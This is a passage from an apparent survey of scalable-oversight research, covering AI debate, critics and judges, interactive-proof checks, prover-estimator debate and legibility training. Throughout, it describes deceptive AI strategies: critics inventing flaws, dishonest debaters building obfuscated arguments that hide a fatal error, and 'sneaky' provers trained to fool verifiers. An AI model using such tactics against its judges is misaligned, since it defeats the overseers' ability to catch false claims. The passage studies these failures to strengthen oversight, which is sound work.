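Critics also invented flaws, more often for programs than for puzzles. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that they disputed a correct answer in 0.8% to 1.7% of puzzle debates and 3.0% to 10.7% of programming debates. One critic traced a correct program but left out a line that reduced a counter at the end of each step, so it got the wrong output. It repeated the same trace after the proposer pointed out the missing line. In a puzzle debate, a critic worked out the right rule but misread a 6 in the proposed grid as a 7, and it kept to that reading after the proposer quoted the row again.

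Anyone can settle the dispute about the grid by looking at the cell. The faulty trace is harder to expose, because the judge has to follow the program line by line or run it, which these judges couldn't do. Elasky and colleagues suggest that this is why invented objections are more common for programs. A judge can check a false rule against several example grids, but a false trace looks plausible to anyone who doesn't run the code.

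If a lay judge had been able to run the programs, she could have settled most of these disputes. For the tree, she could work out with simple arithmetic that 3 and 3 give an impossible total, then enter them to see whether the program accepted it. For the other program, she would see that it returned 4 when *n* was 0, but she would still need a reason to believe that the answer should be 1. A critique is most useful to a layperson when it reduces the dispute to one input whose correct output is obvious.

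No human study with comparable pairs of critics and judges shows whether people would use objections in this way. The closest evidence comes from Saunders and colleagues and from McAleese and colleagues, whose participants found more flaws with a critic's help. The student programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run code but relied on two or three simple tests, and a critic could have given them the test they hadn't thought of. But a student who can write Python is far better able to check a critic's claim than most people who now receive programs from an AI.

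The gain also depends on how weak the judge is. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pair with the same model as the critic, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did well without help. Lay overseers are at the weak end of the range, so they have the most to gain from a critic that knows more than they do, but they are also the least able to check what it tells them.

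An earlier experiment by the same group, on another collection of programming tasks, went much worse. The judge wrongly accepted answers at a rate of 90% with debate, compared with 30% when it saw the answer alone. The group attributes this to errors in the answer key. An automated review later flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, including one whose description specified ten dates but whose test required nine. A judge that followed the description and accepted a program with ten dates would have been marked wrong. The explanation is plausible, since the key had clear mistakes, but it comes from the group that ran the experiment and wanted to know why debate had failed.

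### Guides to online research

A research guide suggests where to look for an error but leaves the judge to find it with outside sources, whereas a critic claims to have found one. Recchia and colleagues tested such guides in their second study, with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who each answered 48 questions over several weeks, on the same four subjects as in the first study. For each question, participants guessed first, then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using any other AI. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

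Half of them also received a list of six questions to research, written by GPT-4, which had also written the answer. One problem asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*, and GPT-4 explained that the first means "cry" and the second "scream". The list gave high priority to looking up both words, which is what a layperson with a dictionary should do. But three of the other four questions were about wording the options shared or translations neither option offered, so answering them could not have helped a layperson choose.

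The guides did not help. People with a guide got 73% right and people without one got 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with a guide did significantly worse, at 72% compared with 74%. The difference disappeared in the second wave of 39. By then the researchers had improved the instructions and added a $15 bonus for the most right answers, but the second wave was also too small to detect an effect of that size.

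When GPT-4 was right, people with a guide moved less towards its answer than people without one, but when it was wrong, both groups moved equally far. The guides therefore seem to have made people more hesitant about right answers without helping them catch wrong ones.

Ten other people answered the same questions with online research alone. They also got 73% right on average, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Among those who saw the answers without a guide, most scored within a few points of the 75% they could have scored by copying GPT-4. The answers seem to have raised the scores of the weakest participants and lowered those of the strongest. This comparison is tentative because the group was small and people were not assigned to it at random.

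People got less from the two sources of help than they could have. If GPT-4 and an unaided researcher made mistakes independently, at least one would have been right on about 93% of the questions. Their mistakes probably overlapped on the hardest questions, which would lower that figure, but someone who could tell which one to believe should still have done noticeably better than 74%.

### Why access to sources was not enough

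The guides are part of the reason. Subject experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions, and half of the high-priority ones, were likely to help a layperson. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, the list usually included at least one helpful question, but often fewer than half were helpful. Participants had to pick those out without knowing the subject. Recchia and colleagues also think the list may have divided participants' attention and left them less time to pursue their own ideas.

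A deeper problem is that GPT-4 wrote both the answer and the guide. If it had been able to identify its false claims, it would presumably have given a different answer. For example, it might apply the wrong rule of evidence law to a case but state that rule correctly. Its guide may then suggest checking whether the answer states the rule correctly and whether the facts meet the rule's requirements. Both checks would succeed without leading the judge to the rule that should have applied.

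The language-model judges of grid puzzles failed in the same way. According to the review in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, in 89% to 100% of the cases where they accepted a wrong answer, they had adopted the proposer's rule and checked only whether the answer followed it. An aid can expose a mistake in the starting point only if it comes from outside the reasoning that produced the answer. An independent critic can do this if it doesn't share the mistake.

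People without a guide could use the same web pages and did no better, so the quality of the guides explains only why the guides didn't help. In both groups, research made people more confident even in GPT-4's wrong answers, which Recchia and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. People usually start a search from the statements they are given, and most of those can be true even when the verdict is wrong.

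The topics were also difficult, and twenty minutes may not be enough to learn the relevant part of evidence law. But few participants in the second wave took longer, although they were allowed to and had money at stake. They may not have known they needed to, since a person who is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to keep searching.

### Answering before the AI does

Some aids give the judge no new information but try to make her use what she has. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, called them cognitive forcing functions, a term from medical decision-making for devices that interrupt a quick, habitual judgment. They tested three with 199 people who received an AI's suggestions and explanations. One made people decide before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the last showed it only if they asked. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions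 with these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation. They liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

People who accept fewer wrong suggestions from an AI may only have become harder to persuade, as a later experiment on deciding before seeing the AI's answer suggests. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional finding before they saw the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, their threshold for accepting its advice had risen, with no sign of a rise in their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Radiologists can also draw on expertise for a first answer, whereas a layperson's first answer about evidence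 law is close to a guess, and feeling bound to defend it could make her judgment worse.

Both experiments used fairly simple AI advice, not the fluent arguments of a current language model. In Recchia and colleagues' two studies, everyone gave a first answer before seeing the model's response. People still deferred heavily, so answering first is not enough. No group skipped this step, so the studies can't show whether it helped a little.

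Answering first also assumes that the judge doesn't know what the AI will claim, but Recchia and colleagues point out that in important cases she will. If engineers ask her whether a powerful model is honest in claiming to share their goals, she knows the model's answer before she sees it. She may also expect the model to be capable, since someone is paying her to evaluate it. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect and propose that experimenters reproduce it deliberately by showing judges the AI's answer before the judges use the method being tested.

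### Checklists

A checklist lists what the judge should do before deciding. The research guides, which resembled checklists tailored to each question, are the closest this literature comes to testing checklists with people. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues gave all participants the same advice on how to question the model, so they couldn't measure whether the advice worked.

Elasky and colleagues unintentionally tested a general checklist in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, because it was part of their language-model judges' instructions. Its four items were to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, name a specific failing input before rejecting a program, and lean towards accepting when in doubt. When they removed all four, the judge in the larger Qwen pair improved from 0.69 to 0.77 without a critic, while its score with a critic hardly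 changed. About half of the critic's original benefit had therefore come from the checklist making the judge worse on its own. The benefit fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, and they regard the lower figure as the sounder estimate.

The requirement to give a failing input led the Qwen judge to produce one. In one debate, the proposer and the critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge claimed that the program would overwrite the last item of a list whenever a certain variable was −1. The line just before the one the judge quoted prevents this. A person who has to write down a fault before she can finish might make the same mistake, particularly if she can't tell a real fault from a plausible one.

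Removing the checklist had the opposite effect on the gpt-oss judge, whose scores fell by two to seven points. Some of that drop came from verdicts the software couldn't read because of their format, so the checklist may have helped mainly by keeping the judge's output in the right format. Instructions that improve one judge can evidently harm another, and neither result is much evidence about people.

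The authors propose, but have not tried, asking the judge to compare the proposer's way of looking at the problem with the critic's and name the strongest check that could tell them apart before giving a verdict. They also suggest rewarding the critic for small counterexamples and for clearly stating which premise would change the verdict if it were false. In the Lojban question, this would have led a judge straight to the one word that differs between the two translations. But in a question about which rule of evidence applies, naming the decisive check takes some knowledge of the law, and a lay judge would probably have to get it from the critic.

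## Splitting a claim into parts that a lay person can check

A lay judge who relies on a critic to name the decisive check has to trust that the critic named the right one. Interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s, require less trust. A prover with unlimited computing power makes a claim to a verifier who can do only a limited amount of work. The verifier chooses what to check, usually at random, and knows in advance how likely a false claim is to fail.

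Soundness sets an upper limit on how often the verifier accepts a false claim, and completeness sets a lower limit on how often she accepts a true one from an honest prover. Conventionally, she accepts a false claim at most a third of the time and a true one at least two thirds of the time. She can bring these rates as close to 0 and 1 as she likes by repeating the exchange and going with the majority.

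A soundness bound is much stronger than a low false acceptance rate in an experiment, because it has to hold for every false claim and every strategy the prover might use. Eloquence cannot help the prover, because only the checks count towards acceptance. By contrast, Judge B's 40% false acceptance rate was measured on wrong answers from one AI, and a better liar could have raised it.

### Testing a product of matrices

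In 1977, Rusins Freivalds published a test of this kind for matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). An AI gets the last entry wrong and claims that the product is C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

The judge flips a coin for each column of C and writes down the results as a list *t* of zeros and ones, so there are four possible lists. She multiplies B by *t* by multiplying the entries in each row of B by the matching entries of *t* and adding up the products. She then multiplies A by the result and compares the outcome with C times *t*.

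| *t* | A × (B × *t*) | C × *t* | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fails |

A wrong product of any size passes with probability at most 1/2. Let D be the difference between the true product and C, and suppose its entry in row *j* and column *k* is not zero. Whatever the other coins show, changing the *k*-th coin from 0 to 1 changes the *j*-th entry of D × *t* by the value of that entry. The *j*-th entry of D × *t* can therefore be zero for at most one of the coin's two values, and C fails the check whenever it is not zero.

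If the judge runs the check five times, flipping new coins each time, a wrong product passes every time with probability at most (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. For large matrices, checking takes much less arithmetic than multiplying. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each in the ordinary way takes about two billion additions and multiplications, while five checks take about 30 million.

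The judge must flip the coins after the AI has committed to C. If the AI had the result (1, 0) in advance, it could put anything in the second column of C and still pass. She also has to believe that the test works. If she can't follow the argument about D, she has to trust mathematicians on that, but she doesn't have to take the AI's word for this product.

People make mistakes, however. If the judge wrongly fails a correct product in 3% of checks, it passes all five with probability 0.97⁵, or about 86%, so she rejects about one correct product in seven. Ten checks would reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to less than one in a thousand, but only 74% of correct products would pass.

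### Guarantees that allow for human error

Zhang and colleagues model the verifier as a human judge who has limited time and sometimes gets a check wrong, whereas classical theory assumes an algorithm that never makes mistakes. In their protocol, the claim stays fixed while the judge asks the AI for details and checks them. She rejects the claim if any check fails. Each passed check raises an evidence score that starts at 1, and she accepts when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of false acceptance she will tolerate. If she runs out of rounds before that, she rejects. She can also ask for clarification, which uses up a round but adds no evidence.

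Let *q* be the highest probability with which a false claim passes a check that the judge carries out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that she carries it out correctly. The probability that a false claim passes in practice is then at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

This formula assumes the worst case, in which a false claim passes every check the judge carries out incorrectly. Each pass multiplies the evidence score by 1/*q̄*. For Freivalds' test, *q* is 0.5, so a judge with *c* = 0.97 has a *q̄* of 0.515, and each pass nearly doubles her score. If she tolerates a 5% risk, she needs a score of 20. Four passes raise her score to about 14, and five raise it to about 28.

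Zhang and colleagues prove that for every false claim, whatever the AI does,

P(the score ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ.

The reason is that a false claim passes with probability at most *q̄*, and a pass multiplies the score by 1/*q̄*, so the score cannot grow on average. Likewise, a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding £20. The limit on the score holds even if the rounds are not independent and the AI adapts its replies to everything that has happened.

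For a true claim, the judge also needs useful replies. Let *a* be the lowest probability that an honest AI gives an adequate reply in a round, and let *K* be the number of rounds needed to reach the threshold. Then

P(the judge accepts a true claim) ≥ (*a*₁*c*₁) × (*a*₂*c*₂) × … × (*a*ₖ*c*ₖ), with *k* = *K*.

If the AI replies adequately 99% of the time and the judge checks correctly 97% of the time, five rounds give a lower bound of about 82%. To guarantee 90%, their combined failure rate could be only about 2% per round. The judge can't reach 90% by doing fewer checks, because four would leave the risk of false acceptance above 5%.

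### When several small checks beat one large one

The judge could instead multiply the matrices herself and compare the result with C. She will catch every wrong product if she makes no mistakes, but a single mistake may lead her to accept one. With five random checks, she accepts a wrong product only if it passes all five.

Zhang and colleagues compare the two methods for 20-by-20 matrices, giving the judge the same total effort for each method. They aim to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. The bounds below are in percent.

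| | One full multiplication | Five random checks |
|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted, at most | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| True claims accepted, at least | 93.8 | 91.1 |

Only the five checks meet both targets. But the result depends on assumptions about how hard each task is for a person. In their model,

*c* = *f*(effort, expertise) × exp(−load / *r*(expertise)),

where load represents how much the judge must read and keep in mind. They set the load at 0.20 for the full multiplication and between 0.010 and 0.014 for each small check. If the load of the full multiplication were 0.10, it would accept at most 3.4% of false claims and at least 96.6% of true ones, and the advantage of splitting would disappear. Splitting pays only if it makes each check much easier, since the judge has less effort to spend on each and more chances to make a mistake. Experts gain less from it, because they can handle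 larger checks.

Nobody has measured these loads or error rates in people. An average from an experiment wouldn't be enough, because *c* has to hold in every round against an AI that may deliberately make accurate replies confusing.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with language models on both sides and no people. The verifier model chose its own questions and accepted whenever it was satisfied, so the theorems didn't apply. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers without revision and 15% of its wrong ones. On 513 questions from a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the verifier may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder claims and questioned only what it partly understood. A lay overseer with no prescribed checks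 is in much the same position.

When Sonnet was told to defend wrong answers to the 198 science questions, Haiku accepted only 6% to 9% of them, a lower rate than for Sonnet's honest mistakes. A likely explanation is that the deliberate lies covered every question, including those Haiku could have answered alone, whereas Sonnet's own mistakes were mostly on hard questions.

### One violation among 200 requirements

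In Freivalds' test, a single wrong entry makes at least half of the possible checks fail. Few claims have a test like that, and for most claims the judge can only check a sample of the parts. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 200 requirements and violates one. If the judge checks 20 at random, she has a one in ten chance of finding the violation. To have a 95% chance, she would have to check 190.

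Zhang and colleagues work through a schedule of ten sessions, which gives 100 requirements. If the organiser picks a requirement at random each time, with repeats allowed, and checks it correctly 90% of the time, she needs 332 checks to keep the risk of false acceptance below 5%. If she picks only one in five at random and follows her own suspicions for the rest, she needs 1,663. She would do better to go through the list once. Neither long review could usefully guarantee that she would accept a schedule with no conflicts, because she would have so many chances to make a mistake.

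Sampling works much better when a false claim must contain many errors. If the schedule violated 20 of the 200 requirements, 20 random checks would find at least one violation about 89% of the time.

### Errors that neither side can find

An opponent who knows where the error is can point it out, so the judge doesn't have to sample. In the dispute over the charity's travel costs, the second AI could lead the trustee to the false hotel bill because it had added up the receipts. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes "obfuscated arguments", which are long arguments with a fatal error that the honest debater can't locate. They defeat this method. When people debated physics questions before judges who reasoned carefully but knew little physics, a dishonest debater could often build such an argument.

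Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors and splits the claim in two: no factor lies below some number X, and none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one half is false but can't tell which, since anyone who could always tell would be able to factor the number. If the debate continues into smaller and smaller ranges, the judge will almost certainly end up with a range that contains no factor.

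A debater can build such an argument for almost any false claim. Suppose it has to defend the claim that an unsafe bridge is safe. It picks a statement that neither side can settle, for example that the steel came from a certain mill. It then makes two claims: that the steel came from that mill, and that if it did, the bridge is safe. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. Exactly one of these claims is therefore false, and nobody can tell which without knowing where the steel came from. The debater can split both claims again the same way. After ten rounds, one claim in 1,024 is false.

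The judge can't reject every argument in which an opponent claims there is an error but can't find it, because a dishonest opponent can make the same claim about a sound argument. In both cases she sees a long chain of reasoning, with one debater defending it and another disputing it. Checking a step is unlikely to tell her which case she is in, because the step will almost certainly be right even if the argument is flawed.

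Honest arguments in these debates were also hard to judge. Two of them already had around 30 statements each when less than half written out. Where the debaters finally disagreed, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough that its conclusion would be wrong only if it had many flaws. This excludes much of what experts know. An expert may have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer because she has seen hundreds of similar cases, yet be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check. Their evidence consists of worked examples, and they did not measure how often such arguments succeed. An experienced physicist might find some of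 the flaws that their debaters missed.

### Estimating doubt instead of locating the error

In the RSA-2048 debate, the honest side lost because it had to say which half of the claim was false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side only has to say how doubtful each part is. One AI, the prover, defends an answer and divides it into parts. The other, the estimator, assigns each part a probability of being true.

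1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the original claim is true. The prover earns a few points on average if the estimator agrees with its answer.
2. The prover calls the probability too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a small number of subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. These imply a new probability for the claim itself.
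4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the two AIs repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. When they reach a question small enough for a person, her verdict takes the place of the estimator's new probability.

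Now suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime. The estimator gives this a probability close to zero. When the prover splits the range in two, the estimator gives each half a 50% chance of containing no factor but rules out both halves being free of factors. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the split. The prover can continue with either half, but it can't determine whether 50% is too high or too low for that half, so on average it gains nothing there either.

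An honest prover can still beat an estimator that gives a true claim too low a probability. If the estimator keeps its probabilities too low in every round, they will eventually contradict the person's verdict. If it switches to honest figures earlier, they won't match the ones it gave before. Later rounds carry more points, so the prover recovers whatever it lost while the estimator's low figures were consistent with each other.

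Splitting a claim into parts works only if the argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of the published studies found to work. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 10, because if each step has a 10% chance of being wrong and exactly one step, not necessarily the same one, is wrong every time, the conclusion is certain to be false.

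An estimator can defeat an unstable argument by doubting each step slightly. This is the right response to an obfuscated argument, but a dishonest estimator can do the same to a sound one. The protocol cannot distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejecting a sound argument safer than accepting an obfuscated one. The protocol may therefore help a lay overseer with a verdict based on many studies, but not with a long proof in which every step matters.

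The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim of its honest argument. If it can, and the argument is stable, their theorem guarantees it an average score of at least

1 / ρ^(*d*+1),

where *d* is the number of levels. Against a suitable estimator, no prover can score more on average than

P(the prover's answer is right) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a small margin. A prover therefore does best by giving right answers, even though nobody ever locates the error in an obfuscated argument.

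Achieving the margin can take a lot of computation. With ρ at 4 and five levels, the guaranteed score is 1/4,096, so η has to be even smaller to separate honest provers from dishonest ones. The theorem's bound on the estimator's work grows with 1/η² and 2^(3*q*), where *q* is now the number of subclaims per split. The second factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove only that a suitable estimator exists. Their construction uses the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find the estimator some other way.

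The theorem assumes that the person's final verdict is correct. If the last question is whether a receipt shows £15,600 and the trustee misreads Hong Kong dollars as pounds, the prover can still win with a false claim. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it suits training better than a decision about one particular answer. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and corrected the error. The experts missed a flaw in their own proof at first, which is a reason to doubt that laypeople could check such arguments.

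### Judges who each see one step

Experiments with people have tested a simpler way to divide the work. In *Evaluating arguments one step at a time*, the research organisation Ought (2020) wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step of an argument, without the review. When judges saw only the main claim, their verdicts were no better than chance. Combining verdicts on separate steps did better, because participants flagged implausible steps in some of the arguments for false claims.

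But as Zhang and colleagues summarise the results, people's judgments of the same kind of step varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Errors on individual steps add up quickly. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each checked by a different judge, and judges wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time and catch a false one 60% of the time. A sound argument passes all ten judges with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An argument with one false step passes with probability 0.4 × 0.9⁹, or about 15%. The judges pass sound arguments more often than flawed ones, but they reject almost two thirds of the sound ones.

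Some errors also go unnoticed when nobody sees the whole argument. A word may mean one thing in an early step and another in a later one, so that each step looks acceptable by itself. Barnes and Christiano encountered this trick in their debates and responded with a form of cross-examination. When an AI makes a statement, the experimenters save a copy of the AI. Its opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy answers without information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. If the AI has used a word in two ways, the copy's answer is likely to contradict one of them. In debates between people, who can't be copied, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

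Barnes and Christiano also found arguments in which every statement was true but the whole was misleading. If separate judges each checked one part of such an argument, none of them would find anything to reject. Barnes and Christiano therefore let the honest debater dispute the inference by asking which answer the subclaims support when taken together.

### Training an AI to write checkable solutions

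Judges need fewer protections if the AI writes in a way that makes errors easy to see. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to write "legible" arguments, whose reasoning is clear and easy to check. In their method, a small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong ones that fool it. The verifier then trains on their new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

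The small verifier stands in for a person of limited ability, but Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge, in limited time, whether solutions were correct. As training went on, people became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. A style that suited a small model therefore also suited people, which is encouraging because developers can't have people judge every training example.

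The decline on sneaky solutions limits what a lay judge gains. She can follow solutions more easily if she knows that her AI is the helpful prover, but if she doesn't know which kind of prover she has, the same training has made a dishonest one more dangerous. Wen and colleagues found a similar increase in false acceptance when they rewarded models with imperfect stand-ins for human approval. Unlike their models, the helpful prover is also rewarded for being correct. Someone must know the right answers to give that reward, and no one has yet shown that a model trained on such questions will write equally honest and legible solutions when nobody knows the answer.

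Research on self-proving models moves the check from training to use. In Zhang and colleagues' description, developers specify a fixed verifying algorithm in advance, and the trained model has to prove each answer to it separately. The algorithm's soundness holds against any prover, including a deceptive one, but the model's success rate at proving its correct answers is an average over the questions it receives. Relying on the verifier is safer for a user than relying on a model's honest-sounding style, but it works only for questions where someone can write such an algorithm.

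### Proof assistants and the meaning of a theorem

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AIs in a debate could be required to supply Lean proofs for their mathematical subclaims and use probabilities for the rest. Making an argument long would then not help to hide an error in it, because the computer can check all 1,024 steps without being told where the error is.

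A layperson can run the proof assistant without understanding the proof. If it accepts the proof, she learns that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, but she still has to check whether that statement means what the AI claimed in plain language. Suppose an AI claims to have proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Its formal statement is that for every number *n* there are primes *p* and *q*, both greater than *n*, that differ by at most 2. This doesn't require *p* and *q* to be different. Since any prime differs from itself by 0, the statement follows from the much easier fact that there are infinitely many primes. The proof assistant would correctly accept the proof, even though it proves nothing about twin primes.

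A careful layperson might notice this omission in an English statement, but she would have little chance of finding it in a Lean definition several files away from the theorem. Zhang and colleagues mention the same difficulty for their own guarantees, which apply only to the claim as formalised. The conference organiser can compare the list of requirements for the schedule with what she wants, because she understands both. For a theorem in advanced mathematics, she may understand neither the formal statement nor the English one.

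In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematics manuscripts produced by an AI model, only some of them formally verified. A lay reader of a verified manuscript still needs an expert to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the claim in the text. This can be far less work than checking the proof, and experts who disagree can point to a particular line. If a manuscript has not been formally verified, someone has to follow the whole argument, and the reader depends on that person's skill and patience as well as on the AI.

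A reader with no expert to consult could ask a separate AI to translate the formal statement back into English without showing it the original claim, then compare the translation with that claim. In the twin prime example, the translation should reveal that *p* and *q* may be the same number. But if both AIs misread a definition in the same way, the two sentences will match and the reader will miss the mistake.
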